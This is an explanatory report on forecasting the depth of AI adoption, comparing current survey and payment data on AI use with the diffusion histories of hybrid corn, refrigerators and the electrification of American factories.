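# Forecasting the Depth of AI Adoption from the Histories of Earlier Technologies

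## What does it mean to adopt a technology deeply?

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology among the people, households and firms that could use it. Economists have traced it for seeds, factory machines, medicines and consumer goods, usually starting with a count of users. By that count, artificial intelligence (AI) has spread fast, especially the generative kind that writes text or code on request. But most users rely on it for only a small part of their work, and a count of users cannot show whether that part will grow. To predict that, forecasters look to earlier technologies, and their forecasts depend heavily on which one they pick. People kept using electricity for more activities for decades after it spread, whereas the uses of the household refrigerator stopped expanding.

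### Breadth and depth

Breadth is the share of people, households or firms that use a technology at all. Depth is how much of an adopter's work or activity is done with the technology. Economists call breadth the extensive margin and depth the intensive margin. In a policy briefing on AI, the Washington research institute Brookings (2026) defines breadth as how many firms and workers adopt it and depth as how far it changes workflows and production, and says broad-based growth needs both.

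The traditional measure of diffusion, the number of adopters divided by the number of possible adopters, covers only breadth. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the field, point out that it counts a company as one adopter whether a single worker uses the technology or all of them do. Their remedy is to measure total use per person, which combines breadth and depth in one number. Card payments per person, for instance, equal the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the payments each cardholder makes. If a fifth of the population holds cards and each holder makes 100 payments a year, the total is 20 payments per person. The result is the same if everybody holds a card and uses it 20 times a year, although the two situations are very different for a forecaster.

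*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) uses "deep adoption" differently, to mean AI that performs tasks inside a company's business processes rather than a stand-alone tool that employees consult. By that definition, an employee who does half her work through a chatbot is not a deep adopter, although she is one if depth means the amount of work done with the technology. The two kinds of depth probably tend to occur together, but a figure for one cannot be used as a measure of the other.

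### Diffusion curves and ceilings

A diffusion curve is the path of adoption over time. It is often S-shaped, slow at first, then fast, then flat. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, studied how American farmers took up a new kind of seed and found that three numbers summed up the curve in each region: when it began, how steeply it rose, and the level at which it flattened. That last number is the ceiling. Saturation is the state in which adoption has reached it. The formula that economists most often fit to such data is the logistic curve:

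$$L_t = \frac{\delta_1}{1 + e^{-(\delta_2 + \delta_3 t)}}$$

Here $L_t$ is adoption at time $t$, $\delta_1$ is the ceiling, $\delta_3$ sets the speed, and $\delta_2$ moves the whole curve earlier or later. Adoption grows fastest at half the ceiling, then slows in a mirror image of how it sped up.

The ceiling on adoption need not be 100%. In most of the Corn Belt, farmers ended up planting nearly all their corn acreage with hybrid seed. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where yields were low and unreliable, they stopped at roughly 30 to 60%, because the seed was worth buying only for better or irrigated land. Adoption there was saturated once the seed had reached that land. Griliches also warned that better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise the ceilings. A constant ceiling still fitted his data in nearly every area outside the most marginal ones, but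 changes in the ceiling could matter a lot for a technology that improves as fast as AI does.

Farmers also adopted hybrid corn in stages. Almost none planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it, so the share of farmers using the seed was higher than the share of corn land planted with it.

The S-curve describes the number of adopters well, but it fits worse when the measure includes how much each adopter uses the technology. Comin and Mestieri report a test of the logistic curve on 3,921 technology-country pairs, using measures that combine breadth and depth. The curve fitted badly in 53% of them. The most common failure, in 1,098 pairs, was a ceiling that kept rising, including for cars, personal computers and televisions. Rising incomes surely explain part of this, since the measures are totals scaled to population or output and richer people buy more of most things.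 But the result is a reason not to assume that total use flattens when the number of users does.

### Tasks, automation and augmentation

Economists measure how much work a technology does by using the task as a unit. A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as drafting a letter or reconciling an account, and a job is a bundle of tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains technology's effect on employment through the way an economy divides tasks between labour and capital (machines and software). In task automation, the technology does a task that a person did before, while in augmentation it helps the person do it.

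The distinction between automation and augmentation is simple to state but hard to apply. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) applied it to conversations with Claude, the AI model made by their employer, Anthropic. They counted two patterns as automation: "directive" use, where someone hands over a task and takes the result with little back-and-forth, and "feedback loops", where the person hands over a task but returns with corrections as needed. They counted three as augmentation: asking for explanations, working through a task with the model, and asking it to check one's own work. Anthropic (2026) kept the same five types in its March report.

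By June, Anthropic (2026) was also rating how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). This is a better measure of depth, because people and Claude can divide the work very differently and still produce the same thing. When people produced a blog post or article through Claude's chat and office products, the median conversation had 13 rounds. In Claude Code, a tool to which users delegate longer jobs, the median session that produced a post or article had one human prompt.

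Even so, a conversation with an AI may cover only part of a task. Someone who has an AI write one paragraph and puts it into a report she is writing herself has automated the paragraph but augmented her work on the report. The amount of automation a study finds therefore depends partly on how finely it divides the work.

*The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats adoption as a matter of degree. It models a worker who has a fixed amount of time and attention and decides how much of it to spend on an AI tool that needs supervision. In jobs where the tool is just short of being worth the supervision, a small improvement can cause a large jump in use, while use in other jobs doesn't change. The depth of adoption may therefore rise in steps, at different times in different jobs.

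### The layers of depth

Depth is itself made of several quantities, and an invented example shows why that matters. Suppose half of all workers use AI. They use it for a tenth of their tasks, and within those tasks it does 30% of the work. If tasks are of equal size and the users do an average amount of work, the share of all work that AI does is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

A headline that half of workers use AI and a calculation that AI does 1.5% of work can both be right. Because the three numbers multiply, it also matters which of them moves:

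| Change from the starting point | Workers who use AI | Share of their tasks | Share of the work in those tasks | Share of all work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Everyone uses AI, no more deeply | 100% | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| No new users, but deeper use | 50% | 40% | 60% | 12% |
| Everyone uses AI, and more deeply | 100% | 40% | 60% | 24% |

Breadth, the share of workers who use AI, can at most double. Even if every worker adopted AI, the total would reach only 3% without a change in how people use it. Deeper use by existing users alone would multiply the total by eight.

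Each of the three numbers can follow its own diffusion curve, with its own speed and ceiling. Breadth might saturate within a few years while the share of tasks is still in the slow early part of its S-curve. The share of work done within each task might stay flat for a long time, then rise quickly once the tool is reliable enough that people stop checking every line. A plateau in any one of the numbers is therefore weak evidence that their product has leveled off.

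Real data do not divide as cleanly as the example. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, separates three layers: whether a firm uses AI, in which business functions, and for which tasks its workers use it. The layers do not nest, because workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it, and some firms adopt it without their workers using it in their tasks. Anyone who multiplies the layers together therefore has to measure each one only among the firms or people counted in the previous one, or the result will be wrong. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on firms' use of ChatGPT, finds that adopting firms differ widely in how many employees use the tool, how intensively they use it, and for what.

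Work done also differs from time saved. If AI does 30% of the work in a task but the worker spends a tenth of the task's original time instructing and checking it, the net saving is 20% of the original time. In the example, that would reduce the economy-wide figure from 1.5% of work done to 1% of time saved.

One possible upper limit on the depth of AI adoption is theoretical exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a language model could in principle do. Anthropic compares it with observed exposure, the share of tasks that people already do with Claude. The gap between the two gives only a rough idea of the room left for deeper use, because a model that can do a task may still not be worth using for it, just as hybrid seed may not be worth planting on dry land. Theoretical exposure also rises as models improve.

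### The appliance and the electric grid

Economists call technologies whose use keeps deepening and branching out in this way general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) defines them as technologies that spread to most sectors of the economy, keep improving, and make it easier for their users to invent new products and processes. Steam power, electricity and information technology are the standard examples. The first property is a matter of breadth. The other two allow greater depth, because improvement raises the limit on what each user can do with the technology, and users' inventions create new work for it.

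Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, point out that most technologies have all three marks of a general-purpose technology to some degree, so general-purpose technologies are not a separate kind. The question for AI is therefore how strongly it shows each mark. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, find suggestive evidence that generative AI has all three, but leave open whether firms will carry out the reorganisation it calls for.

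Refrigerators show the marks of deep adoption only weakly. They stop spreading once nearly every home has one, and a second one adds little. A refrigerator does its full job from the day someone plugs it in, so its adoption grows almost entirely in breadth and hardly at all in depth. If AI is like the refrigerator, people have already found the tasks it suits, such as drafting, searching and some coding. New users will settle into the same few tasks, and the amount of work AI does will stop growing once everyone who wants it has it. This could happen even if AI is useful and popular, as refrigerators are.

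People kept finding new uses for electricity long after they had wired their buildings, many of them in machines that nobody had designed when the wires went in. Factories in particular needed decades and a great deal of complementary investment, which is spending on the layout, skills, data, software and organisation that a technology needs before it pays off. The comparison suggests that a worker who uses AI for a tenth of her tasks is like a building with wires and a few lamps, and that most of the use is still to come, from people who already count as adopters.

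The two comparisons overlap because refrigerators run on electricity. Each refrigerator a household bought moved the appliance closer to saturation and also slightly deepened the use of electric power. Baily and colleagues treat ChatGPT as an invention built on OpenAI's underlying models, much as an appliance depends on the grid. Chat assistants could similarly reach their ceiling while the models behind them kept spreading into other software and other work. Anyone who says that AI is saturating therefore has to specify whether they are counting chat assistants or uses of the underlying models.

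The choice of comparison matters because productivity growth depends on how fast the share of work done by a technology is changing, not on how large that share is. Baily and colleagues say that an ordinary innovation raises growth while it spreads, with the effect fading at saturation, whereas a general-purpose technology goes on raising growth for a long time. In the invented example, suppose breadth goes from half of workers to all of them over five years and depth never changes. AI's share of work rises from 1.5% to 3%, or 0.3 percentage points a year, and then stops rising. The economy keeps the productivity gain but gets no further gain. Suppose instead that, after the same first five years, depth climbs for another thirty until AI does 24% of the work. The share then rises by 0.7 points a year over those thirty years, and each year some people's jobs lose tasks or change shape.

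## How widely and how deeply is AI used today?

Published estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. There are fewer estimates of how deeply AI is used, but they agree more closely. In these estimates, most adopters use AI for a few purposes, and few people use it for more than a small part of the week.

### The Census Bureau's count of firms

The main official series on AI use by American firms comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Every two weeks the Census Bureau sends it to about 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. In September 2023 the Bureau began asking whether the business had used AI in the previous two weeks. At first 3.7% said yes, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

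Those figures come from a narrow question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services". A restaurant owner who had a chatbot write her advertisements and sort her tax records could truthfully answer no. EIG, a Washington think tank, lists marketing, accounting and brainstorming among the uses the question left out. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* adds that a software company, which doesn't make "goods" the way a factory does, would hardly know how to answer. The Bureau meant to leave out simple jobs such as drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). But writing is among the most common things workers do with AI, so the exclusion mattered a lot.

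In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the share of firms answering yes rose from 10% to 17.3%. Nearly all of the increase was due to the wording. On the old question, use had grown by 4.0 percentage points in the year to October 2025, or about a third of a point a month. The first reading under the new question came only two months after the September reading, and the Bureau collected no data for most of that time because of a federal shutdown from October 1 to November 13. Growth at the old pace would account for less than one of the 7.3 points. Joining the two series into one diffusion curve would therefore show a surge in late 2025 that did not happen.

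The share rose to 24.6% under the broader question in the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results from the consultancy Kent Applied.

A second break followed almost at once. To comply with an executive order, the Bureau replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in its questions, and since October 19 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the software developer Willison (2026) wondered whether the change would affect the answers. It could lower or raise reported use. An owner who uses a chatbot for invoices may hesitate to call it superintelligence, but the new question also gives more familiar examples, such as generative tools for marketing, product design or coding, where the November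 2025 version named techniques such as machine learning and voice recognition.

The first two surveys under the new wording put the share at 24.2% for October 5 to 18 and 25.0% for October 19 to November 1. Over the previous eleven months the share had risen by about 0.3 points per survey, despite one drop of 1.4 points, and that trend would have put it at about 25.2% by November 1. Either the new term made little difference or its effects cancelled out, but two surveys are too few to tell which.

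The national figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size, but large firms use AI much more. Willison averaged the last six surveys before the October change and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 and 27.9% of those with 50 to 99. Every group below 50 employees falls between 21% and 24%, and firms with one to four employees are slightly ahead of those with five to nine.

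Industry matters about as much. In the spring of 2026, when the national rate was 19.8%, the Bureau found that 39.7% of firms in the information sector (which includes software and publishing) used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and only about 14% in retail. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Census working paper that separates AI use by firm, function and worker task, reports that the 18% of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 accounted for 32% of employment.

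### Payments, executives and workers

Ramp, a spending-management platform, measures AI adoption from its customers' payment records instead of a survey. It counts a business as an adopter in any month when the business pays an AI company for a product or service. By this measure, 55.9% of the businesses in its sample used AI in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that payments miss free tools, AI features inside other software, and how heavily firms use what they buy. Payments can also overstate use, since some firms pay for subscriptions they don't use. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of American businesses, because they chose to use Ramp.

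Surveys of executives give higher figures still. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to survey senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI. The share ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States, where the Census Bureau's estimate for the same months was 18%.

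The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people in the United States used generative AI for work or personal purposes in May 2026. Use at work is lower. Two of the surveys the lab follows show it climbing towards 50%, while a third shows a decline.

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares workers' answers to the same question in seven countries. In January and February 2026, 43% of American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, against 32% across the six European countries, where the share ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. Differences in occupation, industry, firm size and demographics account for a little over half of the gap. Whether employers encourage their staff to use AI statistically accounts for most of the rest, though that does not prove that encouragement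 causes use.

Firms show a similar gap. In 2025, 7% of American firms and 4% of firms in the European Union used AI to produce goods or services. The share of EU firms using AI for any business purpose was five times the share using it for production, which implies about 20%. When the US Census Bureau broadened its question from production to any business function, the measured rate less than doubled. This fits Bick and colleagues' argument that the Bureau's broader question probably still misses some use that the European survey captures.

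Britain's official estimates of the share of businesses using AI range from 32% to 41%, partly because they cover different groups of businesses. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on a telephone survey of 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. The share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, and reached 45% in real estate, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated 35% in June, but only for businesses with ten or more employees. The UK government's *UK business data survey 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 41%, but only for businesses that handle digitised data, which make up 86% of the total. If the other 14% use no AI, the share of all businesses using it is 35%.

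So three official British surveys agree on about a third. Yotzov and colleagues found 71%.

### Why the estimates disagree

The table sets out what each of the main figures counts.

| Source | Who was counted | When | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, from Kent Applied | US businesses with employees | Late September to early October 2026 | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
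| ONS | UK businesses with ten or more employees | June 2026 | At least one AI technology | 35% |
| Bick and colleagues | US workers | January–February 2026 | Generative AI used for the job | 43% |
| Ramp | US businesses in Ramp's payment data | September 2026 | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | US individuals | May 2026 | Generative AI for work or personal life | 62% |
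| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries, through their executives | November 2025–January 2026 | Current use of some AI technology | 69% |

A survey by the consultancy McKinsey gives a higher figure than any of these, with nearly nine in ten respondents saying their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. In *AI adoption in 2026*, the investor Benaich (2026) compares this survey with the Census and Ramp figures and notes that McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of whom worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

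Much of the gap between a quarter and nine in ten probably comes from which firms each survey covers. Census Bureau data from the winter of 2025–26 allow a rough check. They show 18% of firms using AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Counting firms whose workers use AI in their tasks, whether or not the firm has formally adopted it, gives 41% of employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share of employment reaches 60 to 70%. Many of McKinsey's respondents work in firms like these, so most of the gap can be explained without assuming that anyone answered wrongly.

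The mix of firms may not fully explain why survey estimates differ. ONS and Yotzov and colleagues sort AI into similar categories, such as text generation, visual content and data processing, yet their estimates for Britain still differ by a factor of two. ONS attributes such gaps partly to whose view of the firm a survey captures. Low estimates tend to capture direct use by workers or particular functions, while high ones reflect a senior view of whether the firm uses any AI at all. The person who fills in the form for a large company may also not know whether it uses AI. Among US health care businesses in the early October survey, 27.6% said they had used AI, 63.0% said they had not, and about 9% gave neither answer. The Census Bureau's two-week window also lowers its figure, since it excludes a firm that last used AI a month ago.

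Employees can also adopt AI before their firms do. In Britain, 55% of workers told the ONS they used AI for work or education, but only 35% of businesses reported using it. Some of the gap comes from people using AI for study rather than work, and some presumably comes from staff using their own accounts without telling their employers.

The Census Bureau's series is the best of these measures for forecasters tracking how widely AI has spread among all American firms, as long as they don't compare figures across its two breaks. The McKinsey and executive surveys describe larger companies better, but none of these sources measures how much work AI does.

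### How many functions and tasks

The best evidence on how deeply American firms use AI comes from questions about 15 business functions that the Census Bureau added to its survey between November 2025 and early 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer of these functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy (45%) and information technology (41%).

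This measure can understate or overstate how deeply a firm uses AI. A shop with four employees may not have 15 functions, so three could be most of its business. But a firm that uses AI to write a single advertisement counts as using it in sales and marketing.

Workers' use of AI looks much the same. In 23% of firms, workers used AI in their tasks, mainly to write, analyse documents and look things up. Of those firms, 65% reported three or fewer such tasks. Sixty-six percent of firms described using AI for augmentation.

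Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI. Tabarrok compares firms' employment answers from the same winter with those from two years earlier, when about 5% of firms used AI. The share reporting no change in total employment barely moved, from 94.6% to 95.7%, and the few firms that did report a change were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. This is weak evidence about how deeply firms use AI, since a firm can hand many tasks to AI and keep its staff. But if AI were already doing a large share of the work at many firms, more of them would probably report a change in employment.

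In the Census data, employment declines are associated with using AI in more business functions and with spending on changes to operations. Use by individual workers has no such association once the analysis controls for those two factors. These are correlations, and firms that were already shrinking may have been quicker to reorganise around AI. Still, they suggest that a firm can have many staff using chatbots without having automated much.

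### How many staff, and for how long

In 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) began asking British firms how extensively they used AI. Among firms with at least ten employees, 35% used AI and 10% of those users answered "extensively", so about 3.5% of all firms that size were extensive users. In 15% of businesses, more than half of employees used AI in their daily work. Large firms are more likely to use AI at all, but 17% of adopters with fewer than ten employees reported extensive use, compared with 9% of the largest adopters. Large firms were also much more likely to say they were unsure, so ONS treats the results as early indications.

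ONS has a longer series on the average number of AI technologies each adopter uses, which rose only slightly, from 1.4 in late 2023 to 1.6 in June 2026. The number of technologies is a poor measure of depth, particularly for language models, because a firm that uses one for an email a week counts the same as a firm that uses one for all its correspondence, contracts and code.

An earlier UK government survey, *AI Adoption Research* (2025), found that on average only 30% of staff at firms that had adopted AI used it.

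More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported using AI. Average use was 1.5 hours in a typical week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. About nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment over the previous three years, and nearly as many reported no effect on its productivity.

Executives spend much of their time in meetings, so the hours they spend using AI may be a poor guide to use by programmers or translators. Hours will also increasingly understate the work AI does as people delegate longer jobs to it. Someone who spends five minutes instructing an AI agent and then leaves it to write a program for the afternoon could be counted as using AI for five minutes or for half a day.

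Frequency of use is a cruder measure than hours, and it supports the same conclusion. Nearly 90% of the American users in the Stanford lab's tally use generative AI at least weekly, but only about a quarter use it every day.

### Spending and integration

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, in *AI, productivity, and work*, surveyed 734 senior financial executives at American companies and describe AI adoption as "widespread but shallow". Their evidence is mostly about spending. Firms spend little on AI per employee, and subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of that spending at smaller firms and 54% at firms with more than 500 employees. Most firms are renting tools built by others, whereas in the computer investment boom of the 1990s firms bought equipment or wrote their own software.

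Low spending is good evidence that firms have made few of the complementary investments that deep use may require. It is weaker evidence about how much work AI does now, because firms can use a cheap subscription for a lot of work. The spending category also combines training, which is a complementary investment, with chatbot licences, which may need no such investment.

The same executives credited AI with larger productivity gains than their reported changes in revenue and employment imply. The implied gain for 2025 was about 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues suspect that some benefits have yet to reach revenue. Executives, like most people, may also find it hard to judge how much time a tool saves.

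*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* uses annual reports to measure how far companies have built AI into their business processes. These filings should contain less hype than press releases because the law forbids companies to mislead investors in them. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company based on every paragraph that mentioned AI, from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI is central to strategy and embedded across the business). In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which meant that they used AI in production and expected a financial result from it. In 2022, only 5% scored 4 or 5.

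Two thirds of the companies with the top score were technology companies. Some of them sell AI, and the scoring does not cleanly separate a company whose product is AI from one whose staff have delegated their work to it. Meta scored 5 because it uses AI throughout its products as well as its operations. Deep integration was therefore rare outside technology, even among the largest American companies. The scores may also undercount deep integration, since a company need not tell investors that its accounts department does its work with a chatbot all day.

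### Time saved

The closest thing to an economy-wide measure of depth is the time workers say AI saves them. Bick and colleagues asked users to estimate this for the previous week, then averaged over all workers, counting nonusers as saving no time. The result was 2.3% of working time in the United States and between 1.0% and 1.8% in the European countries. Averaged over only the 43% of American workers who use AI, the US saving is about 5% of working time, or roughly two hours in a 40-hour week.

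These are people's own estimates, but they roughly match what controlled experiments have measured for particular tasks. Time saved is what remains after subtracting the time spent instructing and checking the AI, so AI probably did somewhat more than 2.3% of American work in early 2026.

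## Why did electricity take decades to change factories?

Manufacturers probably began driving machines with electric motors in 1883, but in 1899 the motors made up about 5% of the power capacity in American factories. The share did not reach about 80% until 1929. Manufacturing productivity grew slowly for most of that time and then surged in the 1920s.

The usual explanation is that factory owners first put electric motors where their steam engines had been, and gained little until they rearranged the factory. Devine pieced this history together in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), using engineering journals of the period. The economic historian Paul David made it famous, and in *Computer and Dynamo* he used the spread of the dynamo, or electrical generator, to argue that economists should allow a long time for computers to raise productivity.

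### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts regardless of the order of the production steps. The shafts and belts turned all day even when only a few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A broken line shaft stopped a whole room, and a broken engine stopped the entire factory.

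The first factory owners to switch to electricity usually replaced only the engine. One large motor turned the old line shafts, and the belts, pulleys and machines stayed where they were. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. The mill gained access to cheap water power, sent by wire from a dam upriver. Small workshops gained too, because small steam engines wasted a lot of coal. But in a large plant with a good engine and no cheap source of electricity, steam still cost less.

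In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups and give each group its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor. A department could now work overtime without turning the shafts in the rest of the plant, and a breakdown stopped only one department. Owners also had more freedom in designing the building, since they could put a motor anywhere they could run a wire. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company put up a Connecticut factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive by belt from a central shaft. The machines within each group still depended on a shared shaft.

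Unit drive removed the shafts. Each machine had its own motor, usually mounted on the machine, so managers could place machines in the order of the work and stop hauling material back and forth. With the ceiling clear, they could install overhead cranes and better lighting. Operators could hold a machine at a steady speed, which slipping belts had made difficult. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. A company that wanted to expand could add a department without rehanging shafts.

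A large drawback of unit drive was that it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines. An individual motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, while a group motor only had to meet the average demand of its machines, because they rarely all worked at full power together.

Nobody collected comprehensive data on which factories used which system, so Devine dated the stages from indirect evidence, such as debates among engineers, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities. He concludes that group drive was a major system through the First World War and that unit drive became the most common only in the 1920s. The stages overlapped a great deal. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine turned its line shafts with electric motors until 1962.

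### Cheaper power or more output

Salesmen first sold electric drive as a way to save coal. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a factory's product. A 25% cut in coal use therefore lowered a manufacturer's total costs by 0.75% at most, and by about 0.13% if fuel was only 0.5% of costs. All the costs of driving machinery, including equipment and maintenance, probably came to about 5% of the total.

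The gains in output were much larger. At a meeting in 1901, F. B. Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, summarised manufacturers' reports and said that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. A 20% increase with the same inputs cuts the labour and plant needed for each unit by about a sixth. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works told the same meeting that he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

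These reports came from early adopters, who expected gains and may have been inclined to find them. Some had also reorganised or expanded at the same time. The 20 to 30% figure is therefore best read as what enthusiasts achieved, and later studies of ordinary factories mostly find smaller gains. But even a gain of only 5% would have been several times the best fuel saving.

### The horsepower series and the 1920s surge

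Atack and Bateman's table *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, in the *Historical Statistics of the United States*, is the best long series on the spread of electric power in American factories. Dividing the horsepower of all electric motors by total horsepower gives the familiar S-shaped curve.

| Year | Motors ÷ total horsepower, from Atack and Bateman | Motors' share of machine drive, from Devine | Share of motor capacity running on purchased electricity |
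|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 5% | 37% |
| 1909 | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| 1919 | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| 1929 | 82% | 78% | 64% |
| 1939 | 90% | 86% | 64% |

Writers on electrification quote both 82% and 78% for 1929 because the two figures use different denominators. Atack and Bateman's total adds together prime movers (steam engines, water wheels and other machines that turn fuel or falling water into motion) and the motors that ran on purchased electricity. It leaves out motors that ran on electricity a factory generated itself, because the engines driving the generators are already counted. The numerator does include those motors, so the ratio is not strictly a share.

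The second column comes from Devine's 1982 report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. He counts every motor and the prime movers that drove machines directly, but leaves out the engines that turned generators. By this count, motors made up 33.8 million of 43.2 million horsepower in 1929, or 78%. His method better measures what was turning the machines, though the choice makes little difference before 1919.

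By 1919, motors supplied more than half of the power capacity for driving machinery, but productivity had barely responded. Devine puts growth in output per hour of work at 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year after. The change was more sudden than the second figure suggests, because that figure is an average through 1953. According to the indexes in his article, output per hour rose 72% between 1919 and 1929, or about 5.6% a year, and then only about 2.1% a year until 1953. During the 1920s, manufacturers increased output 64% with 8% more capital and 5% fewer hours of work. Output per unit of capital, which had fallen in every decade since 1879, rose by half.

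David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, find the same break in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. The acceleration reached 13 of the 14 major industry groups, and the fastest-growing industries were scattered widely among them. A technology that nearly every factory was adopting could produce that pattern, but a few inventions in a few industries would not. The industries that electrified fastest also tended to have the largest rises in output per unit of capital, and this link grew stronger over the decade.

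### Why owners waited

David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to old plant that still worked. An owner with a sound steam engine and a building full of shafts had no good reason to scrap either. He could add a motor to the old system cheaply, but the gain was small. To get the large gain, he had to remove the shafts, move the machines and perhaps abandon the building. The best layout for unit drive was a single-storey factory through which materials flowed in a line. It was cheaper to build because it had no heavy overhead shafting to support, but this mattered much less to an owner whose existing factory had years of life left. Many firms got the chance to switch in the 1920s, when investment in new plant was high.

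Cotton mills in North Carolina show how much the age of a plant mattered. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, tracked 714 of them through state labour reports from 1905 to 1926, as the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills that opened after 1915 overwhelmingly chose electricity from the start, while older mills took longer to convert. Only 19 of the 136 mills that entered after 1919 did not use it, some for obvious reasons: three had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electrified.

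Existing mills with steam engines switched to electricity sooner than those with water wheels, presumably because water power cost almost nothing once the wheel was in place. By 1929, cotton mills bought 77% of their power from utilities in North Carolina, where the industry was young, compared with 41% in Massachusetts, where it was old.

Factories also needed a supply of electricity. In 1909, 64% of their motor capacity ran on power they generated themselves, so a manufacturer who wanted motors often had to build a power station first. Alternating current made it possible to send power over long distances, and large steam turbines made it cheaper to produce. Utilities merged into regional networks, and after 1914–17 their prices fell substantially in real terms. By 1919 purchased electricity ran most of the motors. Until the networks spread, a factory's access to electricity depended heavily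 on its location. Damron finds that North Carolina factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away, but factories between 30 and 70 kilometres away were not.

Money was also a constraint. Factories owned by corporations were more likely to have electrified than those owned by individuals or partners, although this mostly reflects corporations' larger investments.

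The last obstacle was that few people knew how to use motors well, and the machines were designed for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their product line to unit drive. That year one engineer argued that electric operation would make no lasting progress until toolmakers redesigned their machines completely around the motor, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple but could not easily change speed, so they were unsuitable for some work until factories moved to more specialised machines. Manufacturers also needed advice on layout. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent them motors and supplied the engineering for free, because the productivity gains did not come automatically.

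Much of this is complementary investment. The electricity supply is different, because a factory owner without a power line could do little except build his own generator. This distinction matters for the dispute over how long reorganisation took.

### How much of the surge came from electricity?

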